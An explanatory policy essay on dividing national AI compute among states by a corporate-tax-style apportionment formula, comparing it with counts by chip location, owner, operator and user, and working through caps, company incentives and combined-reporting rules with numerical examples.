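# Attributing AI compute to states by formula: lessons from corporate tax apportionment

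## Dividing a multinational's profit by formula, and why compute raises the same question

Formulary apportionment divides the taxable profit of a business among the jurisdictions where it operates. The tax authority adds up the profit of all the companies under common control and assigns each jurisdiction a share based on how much of the group's measurable activity (buildings and machines, wages, sales) is there. US states have taxed corporate income this way since Wisconsin began in 1911. To divide profit among themselves, countries mostly use separate accounting, under which each company in the group keeps its own books and reports its own profit.

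AI compute is the processing power that firms use to train and run AI models, and it sits mostly in specialised chips in large data centres. The companies that own those chips work across borders, so measuring each country's compute raises a question that tax lawyers have argued over for more than a century, namely how much of a multinational business to attribute to each country. One possible answer is to divide it by formula, as in corporate tax.

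### Separate accounting and the internal price

Suppose a group has two companies. The first, in a country that taxes profit at 30%, builds a machine for $60. The second, in a country with a 10% rate, sells the machine to a customer for $100. The group makes $40, but how much of that profit appears in each country depends on the price the first company charges the second. At an internal price of $90, the first company shows a profit of $30 and the second $10, and the group pays $10 in tax. If the group lowers the internal price to $65 and changes nothing else, the profits become $5 and $35, and the tax falls to $5.

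Separate accounting uses the arm's length standard to set the internal price, which requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would have charged. In *Using the Experience in the U.S. States to Evaluate Issues*, a US Treasury paper on what national governments could learn from the states, Weiner (1999) traces the American regulations on this to 1935. The standard works fairly well where unrelated companies trade the same goods. But for a patent or a piece of software that only one group owns, there may be no comparable price, and these are also the assets that a group can move most easily. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who propose a tax on AI use in *Position*, point out that the leading AI companies can transfer intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and record the profit there, as other digital multinationals already do.

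A formula takes the internal price out of the calculation, because the sale from one company to the other cancels out when the tax authority adds their accounts together. The $40 becomes the base, meaning the total to be divided. A business with 10% of its property, payroll and sales in a state then owes tax there on 10% of its income.

The drawback of a formula is that it divides profit without establishing where the profit was really earned. Its defenders answer that often no such fact exists. According to Weiner, Wisconsin reasoned in 1911 that profit may arise at every stage of production, so nobody can credit the net profit to one part of the business. Many companies agreed, partly for convenience. In a 1938 survey, most states and most businesses preferred the formula, and one business leader complained that separate accounting was expensive and still required dividing overheads arbitrarily.

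Countries considered the same method and rejected it. A League of Nations committee studied thirty-five tax systems and found some formulas already in use. Spain taxed the branches of foreign firms on the local share of their property or turnover, and Austria had written formulas into its treaties with Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The committee still chose separate accounting in its 1933 draft. It argued that tariffs, currencies and languages already forced companies to keep separate books for each country, which was not true between US states. It also expected almost "insurmountable" difficulties in getting countries to agree on a formula and on how to measure total income.

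Only part of that reasoning carries over to compute. A cloud company can send a job to a data centre in another country without going through customs. Export controls on chips are a kind of tariff wall, but they affect where the hardware goes much more than who uses it afterwards. The difficulty of reaching agreement does carry over, because nothing about chips makes it easier.

### The three-factor formula

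In the late 1800s, the states needed to levy property tax on transcontinental railways. The value of the track inside one state did not capture that state's part in the value of the whole line, so they valued the line as a unit and divided it. When they later taxed corporate income, they applied the same idea but did not agree on a formula. Wisconsin used property, the cost of manufacture and sales. By 1929 sixteen states taxed corporate income, and between them they counted payroll, purchases, accounts receivable and even stock in other companies. Each choice had some logic to it, but because the formulas differed, a company operating in several states might pay tax on more or less than its whole income.

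The National Tax Association, which had been drafting a model business tax since 1915, spent several years looking for the theoretically correct formula and gave up. It concluded that "there is no one right rule of apportionment", and that the only right rule was one the states would agree to use. In 1933 it recommended the most common formula at the time, known as the Massachusetts formula, which weighted property, payroll and sales equally.

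A shared formula is of little use if each state measures payroll differently. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2017), the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws adopted a model statute in 1957, the Uniform Division of Income for Tax Purposes Act (UDITPA). The act kept the three equal weights, defined how to measure each factor, and added a relief clause for cases in which the standard result misrepresents a firm's activity in a state. Adoption was slow, but by Weiner's count 26 of the 38 taxing states used the three factors in 1963, and 44 of 46 did in 1989. Most states have since moved to sales alone. Massachusetts did so in January 2025, according to MassBudget (2025).

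In general form the formula is:

**state's share = sum over all factors of [ weight × (activity in the state ÷ activity of the whole group) ]**

The weights add up to one. UDITPA uses three factors, each weighted one third, which is why practitioners' guides such as Kilpatrick's *State and Local Tax* describe the calculation as adding three fractions and dividing by three. Multiplying the share by the base gives the amount that belongs to the state.

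Each fraction is a state's share of one factor and has no unit, so the formula can add factors measured in different units, such as dollars of wages and acres of land. This is convenient for compute, since chips, employees and customers have no common unit either. The fractions for any one factor add up to one across all the states where the group is active, so the states' overall shares add up to exactly 100% if every state uses the same weights and definitions. American courts have turned this into a test called internal consistency. The Tax Foundation, a tax research organisation, explains that a formula passes if the states together could not tax more than the whole of a company's income when every state adopts it. A formula can pass the test and still produce double taxation, because neighbouring states may use different weights.

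### Chips in one state and users in another

A chip may be located in one state, belong to a company in a second, depend on staff in a third and serve users in a fourth. Arrangements close to this already exist. Tom's Hardware, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained the use of 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips that it could not have bought. A company in Jakarta operates the chips, and the chain of sales began in California. Lawyers regarded the arrangement as entirely legal. Those chips count as Indonesian if compute is attributed to the operator's state, but as Chinese if it is attributed to the user's.

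The US government has since taken an interest in the difference. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms rent chips overseas, and TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) covered a rule meant to end the practice. Renting compute across borders is normal throughout the industry, including among firms not subject to export controls. The United States accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, according to the World Bank's *Compute*, and most countries rely heavily on American providers.

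Digital services taxes, which some countries levy on the revenue of large online firms, show how much the choice of rule can change a national total. *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (2026) uses the same sales to estimate who pays these taxes under two rules. When the study attributes each payment to the country of the subsidiary that made the sale, Ireland is the largest payer, with $1.37 billion of a total of $2.92 billion. When it attributes payments to the country of the headquarters, the United States is the largest, with $3.34 billion of $4.02 billion. The totals differ because a sale in France by an American firm's French subsidiary counts as domestic under the first rule and as American trade under the second.

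An international agreement that capped each country's compute, or required countries to report it, would need a figure for every country. The US framework of January 2025, which Harithas (2025) analyses, similarly limited how many chips countries could import, though Washington has since withdrawn it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis and Manning) records growing calls for AI's benefits to be shared internationally. An agreement that entitled countries to a share of those benefits would also need a figure for every country if it provided that share as compute.

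Existing proposals for AI agreements would collect some of the data needed to attribute compute to states. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven, reporting of compute use in five and caps on chip production in two. In the registry that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, owners tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are. Each chip could therefore be attributed to its owner's country or to the country where it is located. Inspectors don't need to choose between the two, but anyone calculating a national total does. Arms control offers limited help with that choice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which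 listed by name the ships that its parties had to scrap. But each battleship was owned, crewed and used by a single navy, whereas a chip's owner can rent it to others by the hour.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to divide compute itself among states by formula. The closest proposal would divide a tax base. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, want firms to pay a contribution on the value that AI systems and robots add to production, after costs. They would divide the contribution base among jurisdictions by a weighted sum of four terms: usage, revenue, users and physical operations. This is meant to stop firms from escaping the contribution by moving their headquarters. The weights add up to one, as in the corporate tax formula, but the paper does not set them. Three of the four terms depend on where customers are and none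 on where staff are, so the users' state would receive a large share under most choices of weights. Syed and colleagues concede that unless countries adopt the rule together, operators could route their transactions through digital tax havens.

Other writers come close to this idea but do not develop it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists "formulary allocation" among ways to share AI's gains across borders, alongside royalties and internationally governed funds, and does not favour any of them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would give allowances for computation to companies rather than to states. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text a model processes. All the revenue would go to the country where the customer uses the model, whichever country hosts it. This resembles a formula that gives sales all the weight, and it would leave a state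 with many data centres but few customers with almost nothing.

### A company to work with

Suppose an AI company has computing capacity of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its various AI chips together have the computing power of 1,000,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its headquarters are in state A, the home state. Many of its chips are in state B, the host state, which has cheap electricity but few of the company's employees or customers. Customers in state C, the user state, account for more than half of the use. Installed chips serve as the property factor, staff wages as the payroll factor, and customer use as the sales factor.

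| State | Chips | Payroll | Customer use | Equal-weight share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 50% | 80% | 40% | 56.7% | 566,667 |
| B (host) | 40% | 5% | 5% | 16.7% | 166,667 |
| C (user) | 10% | 15% | 55% | 26.7% | 266,667 |

State A's share is (50 + 80 + 40) ÷ 3, or 56.7%. State B's is (40 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3, or 16.7%, and State C's is (10 + 15 + 55) ÷ 3, or 26.7%. The shares add up to 100% apart from rounding.

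Simpler rules divide the same company's compute very differently. Counting by headquarters puts all 1,000,000 H100-equivalents in A. Counting by location gives B 400,000 and C 100,000, while counting by customer use gives B 50,000 and C 550,000. The equal-weight formula gives every state a total between these extremes, but its results don't correspond to any physical stock of chips that an inspector could count. B has 400,000 H100-equivalents in its territory, but the formula attributes 166,667 of them to B and the other 233,333 to A and C.

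The company could also change these figures without moving any chips. If it moved three percentage points of its payroll from A to C, the formula would reassign a third of that, one percentage point of the company's compute, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, from A to C.

The choice of factors matters as much as the figures that go into them. Suppose the three customer terms that Syed and colleagues propose (usage, revenue and users) all follow the customer-use column, and physical operations follow the chips. With the four factors weighted equally, A would receive 42.5%, B 13.75% and C 43.75%, so C, the user state, would overtake A, the home state.

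## Deciding whether compute needs a formula at all

Tax authorities divide profit by formula partly because profit has no physical location. A chip sits in a particular building, draws power from a particular grid, and has a serial number that an inspector can read in person. An agreement could therefore attribute every chip to the state whose territory it sits on, without using a formula. States would not have to agree on factors or weights, or depend on each other's payroll records. This is the most serious objection to a formula for compute, and for some purposes it is decisive.

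A chip's location is enough to attribute its compute to a state only if the agreement is about the chips themselves. Railway track has as definite a location as a chip, but American states still valued each line as a unit because they were taxing a working railway rather than the rails. A treaty on AI might be about chips that a government could seize, but it might also be about which governments can give orders to the companies that run the chips, or about who benefits from them. Researchers already count compute in ways that roughly correspond to these concerns, and a treaty designer should see how far these simple counts go before adding a formula.

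### Counts by location

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts places where the public can rent AI chips. It first counted cloud regions, the areas in which cloud companies group their data centres. In a pilot study, the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* found 187 regions in 39 economies in 2023. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suited to training advanced models, and four more had chips suited only to running them.

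The OECD has since automated the work and now counts availability zones, the smaller units within a region. It sorts chip models into four tiers by what they can do and gives each zone the tier of its best chip. The top tier runs from Nvidia's old A100 to its far more powerful B300, so a zone with a few A100s gets the same rank as a zone with thousands of B300s. The providers do not publish quantities, and the OECD acknowledges that its data show only which chips are available.

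The Oxford study *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, used a similar method and covers nine providers with about 70% of the public cloud market. It counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the countries of the European Union 27. An earlier count by the same researchers, covered by TIME, found more regions with graphics chips in China than in the United States, but eight US regions offered the H100 and none in China did.

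A count of regions makes the United States and China look nearly equal, which they are not. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates quantities from customs records instead. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By number of chips, China's share is about 18%, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimate (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). This share is higher because Chinese firms rely more on weaker chips.

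Customs records miss smuggled chips. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In a separate report for Epoch AI, Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Regulators might narrow that range if they could check chips' locations remotely, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses as a way to enforce export controls.

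A location count can be badly wrong, but this does not favour a formula, because a formula requires the same count of chips for both the base and the property factor, plus figures for payroll and customer use.

### Counts by operator, owner and user

A data centre's location does not determine which governments can give it orders. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, distinguish two grounds for claiming jurisdiction. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct on its territory, or conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

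To estimate how far the nationality principle reaches, Richardson and colleagues searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. For each project they recorded the operator, the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it. Chip counts were disclosed for few projects, so they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

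US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5% of the total, and domestic companies in other countries operated 11%. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36%, perhaps often because the project was still being planned. If the unidentified operators resembled the identified ones, the American share would be about 75%. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and probably understate Chinese operators, so the 48% is a rough figure, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

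Richardson and colleagues then combine the two principles. They take an industry estimate that 54% of the world's compute is in the United States and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives the US government a possible legal hold on 76% of the total. The 54% comes from a count of large data centres of all kinds. For AI chips, Epoch AI puts the US share at 72%, and US companies operate 56%, by value, of the foreign projects reported to involve AI. The same calculation with these two figures gives about 88%.

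Neither 76% nor 88% can serve as a share in a formula, because the host countries keep their territorial claims over the American-run data centres and the same chips are counted twice. If every host's claim is counted alongside the American one, the claims in the first calculation add up to at least 122% of the world's compute. These percentages accurately describe overlapping legal powers, but an agreement could not use them to divide a fixed total.

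Ownership gives a count without this overlap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip sales and allocates the chips to buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It converts each chip model into H100-equivalents by its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US share by owner is at least 71%. The count does not cover where the chips are, and it credits rented chips to the cloud company, so it attributes little compute to OpenAI and Anthropic.

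Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) fills part of that gap with estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns it. The estimates assign compute to the developer, so if a hospital in Brazil sends a question to an American model, the computing is counted under the American company. A sales factor would need the customer's country, which none of these counts includes.

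| Criterion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips (Hawkins and colleagues) | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 |
| Compute delivered since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known chip clusters by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | at least 71% | no figure here |
| Value of data centre projects outside the US, by operator (Richardson and colleagues) | 48% | 5% |

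The clusters in the third row come from a dataset that, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The row's resemblance to the customs estimate is some reassurance about both. A count of buildings gives a different picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, although many of them may contain no AI chips.

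The United States leads in most of these counts, and the choice of criterion matters more to smaller countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) tracks positions in the wider AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, and Vietnamese territory hosts four. Thirty-three countries have cloud AI chips on their territory. If the provider must also be domestic, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries remain, according to the Oxford researchers quoted by ITPro. Hawkins and colleagues add a third level, the nationality of the chip's maker. By that criterion, the United States would be credited with most of the compute in other countries, since most of the chips come from Nvidia.

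### Which count serves which purpose

Inspectors need the count by location because they can enter a building only with the consent of the state it stands in. That state can also cut off the power or seize the hardware. Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers, told TIME that a country with the infrastructure on its territory "can enforce compliance". A treaty meant to keep any one government from holding too many chips should count them by location and ignore staff or customers elsewhere.

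Legal control depends on both the compute's location and the operator's nationality. A government that wants to know which companies it could order to keep records or refuse a customer would look at figures broken down by operator. Liu and Turobov caution that hosting a company's headquarters or one of its sites does not by itself give a government control. Companies may resist, and two governments may give conflicting orders.

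Benefit is harder to assign to one place. The state where the chips are gets construction work, some permanent jobs and faster responses for nearby users, which the OECD lists among the reasons location matters. The owner's state gets much of the profit, and the customers' state gets the services, which may be worth more than the local benefits or the profit.

If the aim is to assign responsibility for how compute is used, the relevant state is the user's, but who counts as the user depends on the case. It is the developer if a company trains a dangerous model, and the customer if a customer misuses an ordinary one. A capacity figure cannot distinguish these cases, because the same chips may train a model one month and serve customers the next.

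A designer could instead publish all the counts side by side and use each for its own purpose. This is better than a formula for monitoring, because an analyst learns more from seeing that state B has 400,000 chips, 5% of the staff and 5% of the use than from seeing only its combined figure of 166,667.

States need a single figure when they have to use it to divide something, such as contributions to a fund or allowances under a shared limit. Even then, one criterion may be enough if the parties accept it. They probably won't, which is the reason to combine several. A host state and a user state that would each reject the other's preferred count might accept a mixture. The National Tax Association recommended its three factors on similar grounds.

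### What the formula does to a location count

In corporate tax, the base is profit and the property factor measures property, so a new machine raises the factor but may or may not raise the base. With compute, both can measure the same chips. If the base is installed capacity, multiplying it by a state's property factor gives the capacity located in that state. In the example, B has 40% of the company's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, so the calculation gives the 400,000 that are physically there.

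The formula for compute therefore simplifies to:

**compute attributed to a state = property weight × chips in the state + base × (payroll weight × payroll share + sales weight × customer-use share)**

The first term is a fraction of the location count. The second term puts the rest of the company's chips into a common pool and divides it among the states according to their shares of staff and customers. With equal weights, one third of each chip is attributed to the state where it is located and two thirds go into the pool. State A, the home state, receives 60% of the pool, State B receives 5%, and State C, the user state, receives 35%.

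Suppose the company installs one more H100 in B. The base rises by one chip, and the payroll and customer-use shares don't change. B's figure rises by 0.367, which is the third of the chip that B keeps plus a small part of the pool. A's figure rises by 0.4 and C's by 0.233, so A gains more from a chip in B than B does.

A mixed formula for compute is therefore a location count that reassigns part of each chip, and the property weight determines how large that part is. If the property factor has all the weight, nothing is reassigned, so counting chips by location is one case of the formula. This makes the objection at the start of the section more precise. Anyone who wants a different weighting has to explain why a state should answer for part of a chip in another state's territory.

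### Answering for chips in another state

Under equal weights, the formula attributes 66,667 more H100-equivalents to A than it hosts, and 166,667 more to C. If a cap applied to the attributed figures, this extra compute would count toward it.

Suppose C's cap is 200,000. C is over it, with 266,667, and would remain over it even if it closed all the company's data centres on its territory and switched off the 100,000 chips in them. The base would fall to 900,000 and C's property share to zero, but C's share of the pool would still be 210,000.

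C could instead restrict its customers, since it has authority over what the company sells on C's territory. It would have to bring its share of the company's customer use down from 55% to 35%. If the company found no new customers elsewhere, total use would shrink along with C's, so C's customers would have to cut their use by about 56%. The restrictions would not change the number of chips the company owns.

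C could also breach a cap without doing anything. Suppose its limit were 280,000 and the company then built a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents in B. C's figure would rise by 23,333 to 290,000. C would have no say in the building permit and could not send inspectors to the site. To check its own total, C would need the company's chip figures for A and B, as well as the company's payroll and customer use everywhere.

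A is in a better position, although its excess also consists of chips abroad. The company is A's own, so under the nationality principle A can order it to report on those chips or shut them down. B's position is the reverse of C's. The formula would attribute only 166,667 H100-equivalents to B, so B would comply with a cap of 200,000 even with 400,000 on its soil. If the cap were meant to stop any government from being able to seize a large stock of chips, the formula would conceal the stock that the cap was supposed to limit.

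Corporate tax avoids most of this trouble because the obligation is a sum of money. A US state can tax its share of the profit from a factory it has never inspected, and the company can pay without changing anything at the factory. A formula for compute would work the same way if the attributed figure set a payment, or a number of allowances that states could buy from one another. C could then pay for its excess. Where an agreement limits physical hardware and relies on each state to enforce the limit at home, the formula fails the test, and a location count is the better rule.

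### What states would want from the figures

A state that taxes profit wants a larger share of it, other things being equal, but a state under a compute cap wants a smaller share of the compute, because whatever the formula attributes to it uses up its allowance. Each state therefore favours one formula for taxing a company's profit and a different one for applying a cap to the same company's compute.

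| State | By headquarters | By chips | By payroll | By customer use | Favourite if it taxes | Favourite under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 | headquarters | customer use |
| B (host) | 0 | 400,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | chips | headquarters |
| C (user) | 0 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 550,000 | customer use | headquarters |

The three states want three different rules under a tax, but under a cap B and C both want to attribute everything to the headquarters, which leaves A with the whole million. A would then insist on a cap large enough to cover it, so negotiating the rule would in practice also mean negotiating the size of each state's cap.

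The reversal changes who has a reason to check the figures. A tax authority loses revenue if it believes a company's false claim that its sales took place elsewhere, so it has a reason to audit. Under a cap, a state that finds undeclared chips on its territory, or customers the company failed to report, only raises its own total. The typical risk under a cap is unattributed compute, rather than the overlapping claims typical of taxation. An agreement with caps would have to assign auditing to other states or to an international body.

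However, states would not welcome every reduction. B may want a low figure but still want the data centre, for the jobs and the tax revenue. Under a mixed formula it can have both to some extent, because it hosts a whole chip but is attributed only 0.367 of one. If an agreement gave states more votes or larger payments from a common fund as their attributed compute rose, each state would argue for a larger figure, as in tax.

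### What companies would gain by moving

Companies respond to a formula by moving whatever it measures. The size of the incentive follows from the formula itself. Suppose each state charges the company a fixed amount for every H100-equivalent attributed to it, either as a tax or as the price of an allowance. The part of the company's bill that comes from one factor is then:

**base × weight × average cost**

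Here the average cost is the average of the states' charges, with each state counting in proportion to its share of the factor. If the base stays fixed, the company can lower this part of the bill only by lowering the average. Taking one unit of the factor out of an expensive state does that, and the effect is smaller the more units the group has in total. For a small change, the saving from each unit removed is:

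**base × weight × (cost in the state − factor-weighted average cost) ÷ group total of the factor**

If the state charges less than the average, removing a unit there raises the company's bill. Moving a unit from one state to another means removing it in the first and adding it in the second, so the average cancels out and the saving depends only on the difference between the two states' charges.

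Suppose A charges $100 a year per H100-equivalent, B charges nothing and C charges $300, and the company has 10,000 employees on equal pay, divided as before. The average charge, weighted by payroll, is 80% of $100 plus 15% of $300, or $125. Moving one employee from C to B then saves the company $10,000 a year, and moving one from C to A saves $6,667. Hiring another employee in A lowers the bill by about $833, even though A charges for compute, because A's charge is below the average and the new job reduces the other states' shares. In effect, the formula taxes jobs in C and subsidises them in A and B.

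Chips need separate treatment because a new chip also adds to the base. Moving an existing chip leaves the base unchanged, so the company saves the property weight times the difference in charges. Moving a chip from C to B saves the full $300 a year under a pure location count and $100 under the equal-weight formula. A new chip in B, where the charge is zero, still adds $110 to the bill under the equal-weight formula, because the formula assigns most of the chip to A and C.

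The best practical argument for the formula is that under a location count, a state with no charge and cheap electricity could attract chips from everywhere, and the formula cuts that attraction by two thirds. But the formula also gives the company a reason to move staff and customer contracts, which a location count does not, and a contract may be much easier to move than a data centre.

The company does not always have to move anything to save money. If it transfers a job in C to an independent contractor whose wages do not count as part of the group's payroll, it saves about $5,833 a year, even though the same person does the same work in the same place.

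## Deciding which companies and which chips are counted

A company that can lower its tax bill by turning an employee into an outside contractor can try something similar with a data centre, by selling the building and chips to a new company and renting them back. Whether the chips still count towards its total depends on how the formula defines which companies belong to the group and what counts as the group's compute. A formula needs both definitions before it can have any factors.

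### Which companies form one business

US states that combine related companies ask whether those companies run a single business, which tax lawyers call a unitary business. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Model General Allocation and Apportionment Regulations* (2017) define a unitary business by two conditions, control and integration. The commission recommends these regulations to the states but cannot impose them.

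Control means more than 50% of the voting power, held directly, through a chain of companies or by a common owner. Companies are integrated when their activities depend on or contribute to one another enough for value to flow between them. An official looks for sales between the companies, shared patents or brands, managers who make decisions for several companies, and savings from buying or administering things together. No single item is essential. Successive steps in one production process almost always form a single business, even when each step runs largely on its own. Sales between the companies count as evidence even at a fair market price, because they give the seller an assured customer and the buyer an assured supply. Neither a passive investment nor an owner's routine review of results is enough to show integration.

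Whether companies form a unitary business is open to dispute. California has no statutory criteria and relies on decades of rulings, according to the California Senate and Assembly Committees on Revenue and Taxation's *Peering Over the Water's Edge* (2026). Some states let companies choose a simpler test based on common ownership alone. That may suit an international agreement better, since its members would have no shared courts to settle what "integrated" means. However, the payroll factor would then include staff from unrelated businesses under the same owner.

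### What goes wrong when each company files alone

The prices that affiliated companies charge each other cancel out only if the tax authority first adds the companies' accounts together, as combined reporting requires. Under separate filing, a state applies its formula to each company's income separately, and that income still depends on what the company pays its affiliates.

California began combining related companies' income for tax purposes in the 1930s, after it found Hollywood studios selling films cheaply to their own distributors in low-tax states. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia required combined reporting by February 2025, according to *Corporate Income Tax Filing Methods* (2025), a survey by the tax research institute ITEP. South Carolina kept separate filing, and a recent case there shows the weakness of that method.

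Tractor Supply, a farm retailer, reorganised in 2001 and moved the purchasing of its stock to a subsidiary, TSC Texas. The move was almost entirely on paper, and the same employees did the same work at the same headquarters in Tennessee. TSC Texas then charged the companies that ran the shops a 9.7% markup on outside suppliers' prices. The parent saved about $13 million in salaries and gave up about $300 million in income. Only the parent paid tax in South Carolina. It made about 80% of the group's sales, but TSC Texas ended up with about 71% of the group's taxable income.

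The state's revenue department required a combined return for 2014 to 2016 and billed Tractor Supply for another $1.38 million. The company objected that the formula was working correctly, because if a tenth of its business was in South Carolina, the fraction should be a tenth, whatever income it applied to. Curtis (2026) rejected this argument for the state's court of appeals in *Tractor Supply Company v. South Carolina Department of Revenue*, because a company could then move its income wherever it liked while the fraction stayed accurate. The company also argued that the department should have corrected the 9.7% instead. The court held that the department could choose any reasonable method under the state's relief clause. Combining the companies cancels the markup, so nobody has to work out the right one.

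With chips as the base there is no markup to inflate, but separate filing would still distort the result. Suppose the AI company in the running example moves its data centres in the host state, B, into a subsidiary. The subsidiary has 400,000 H100-equivalents and all the staff in B, and it rents all its capacity to the parent in state A. The parent has the other 600,000 and all the outside customers. The subsidiary's chips and payroll are all in B and its only customer is in A, so the equal-weight formula gives B two thirds of the 400,000 and A one third.

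| State | Group combined | Two companies filing separately |
|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 566,667 | 548,421 |
| B (host) | 166,667 | 276,667 |
| C (user) | 266,667 | 174,912 |

Registering a company in B reduces the compute attributed to State C, the user state, by about 92,000 H100-equivalents. If C had a cap of 200,000, this would bring it into compliance, although no chip, employee or customer has moved. A formula for compute therefore needs combined reporting as much as a profit formula does.

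### The water's edge

Combined reporting also needs a limit on which affiliates it covers. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Model Statute for Combined Reporting* (2021) includes the whole unitary group worldwide unless the group chooses "water's edge" reporting, which leaves out most foreign affiliates. The choice binds the group for ten years so that it cannot switch whenever the other method would lower its tax.

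California applied worldwide combination in the 1970s, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. But the state gave companies a water's-edge option in 1986, after multinationals lobbied against worldwide combination and foreign governments, notably Britain and Japan, threatened retaliation. Other states followed. By early 2026 only Alaska still required worldwide reporting, and only for certain oil companies. States may now be moving back toward worldwide reporting. Colorado will make it the default in 2027, though with a ten-year water's-edge option, according to PwC's *Colorado enacts worldwide combined reporting regime with water's-edge election* (2026). A California bill introduced in February 2026 proposed to abolish the state's water's-edge option from 2028 (EY 2026).

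Worldwide reporting does not always raise a state's figure. The California committees give the example of a firm with two subsidiaries of equal size, one selling only in the United States and the other only in Europe. Suppose California has 10% of the American sales. Under water's-edge reporting, which here counts only the American subsidiary, California taxes 10% of that subsidiary's profit. Under worldwide reporting, it taxes 5% of the two subsidiaries' combined profit. California therefore gains from worldwide reporting only if the European subsidiary is more profitable than the American one.

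For compute, the boundary would enclose the states that join the agreement. If B stays out and the members adopt a water's edge, the subsidiary's 400,000 H100-equivalents become unattributed compute, and the formula divides only the parent's 600,000. It would attribute 590,000 to A and C together, compared with 833,333 if the members combined the whole group, although the chips in B still serve the same customers.

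The commission's model has two exceptions that might apply to such a subsidiary. The first includes a foreign affiliate in full if its property, payroll and sales shares inside the United States average at least 20%. If the test used the members' territory instead of the United States, the subsidiary in B would average 33%, because it has no chips or staff inside the boundary but makes all its sales to the parent in A. This assumes that internal rentals count as sales. The second exception applies to an affiliate that earns more than 20% of its income from payments for services or intangible property that the rest of the group deducts as an expense. It includes the income and factors connected with those payments, and it probably covers a company that rents chips to its parent.

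An agreement that copied these exceptions would count the chips abroad that serve its members and exclude those of an affiliate that serves only outsiders. Its claim would be narrower than under worldwide reporting, and a non-member might tolerate it more easily. The members would still need data from B and would depend on A to order its own company to supply it.

### Applying the tests to AI companies

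A cloud company's subsidiaries are easy to classify as a single unitary business. One may own the chips, another may employ the engineers and a third may sign the customers, but the parent controls them all and each depends on the others. It is harder to decide how much of the rest of the company belongs to the same business, because one company can run several unitary businesses, each with its own formula. But Amazon's retail division uses some of the company's AI compute, which suggests that its retail and cloud operations are one business. Warehouse workers would then count in the payroll factor alongside the people who run the data centres.

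An AI laboratory that rents from the cloud company is as integrated with it as any subsidiary. It may run its models on chips the cloud company designed, in buildings constructed for it by that company. But the cloud company does not hold most of the laboratory's votes, so the laboratory belongs to a different group. Google DeepMind does much the same work as Anthropic, but inside Google's group. If the chips Anthropic rents from Google belong to Google's base, the payroll factor used to divide them would include DeepMind's researchers but not Anthropic's.

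How a joint venture's chips are counted depends heavily on its legal form. Suppose two companies set up a venture with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it is a corporation and they hold 60% and 40% of the votes, all 100,000 go to the majority owner's group. If they hold 50% each, neither has control and the venture forms its own group. If it is a partnership, the Multistate Tax Commission's *Proposed Model Statute for Combined Reporting* (2006) assigns each partner a share of the business in proportion to its share of the income, however small, so partners with 60% and 40% of the income are assigned 60,000 and 40,000. The partnership rule suits compute better because a one-point change in ownership cannot move the whole venture from one group to another.

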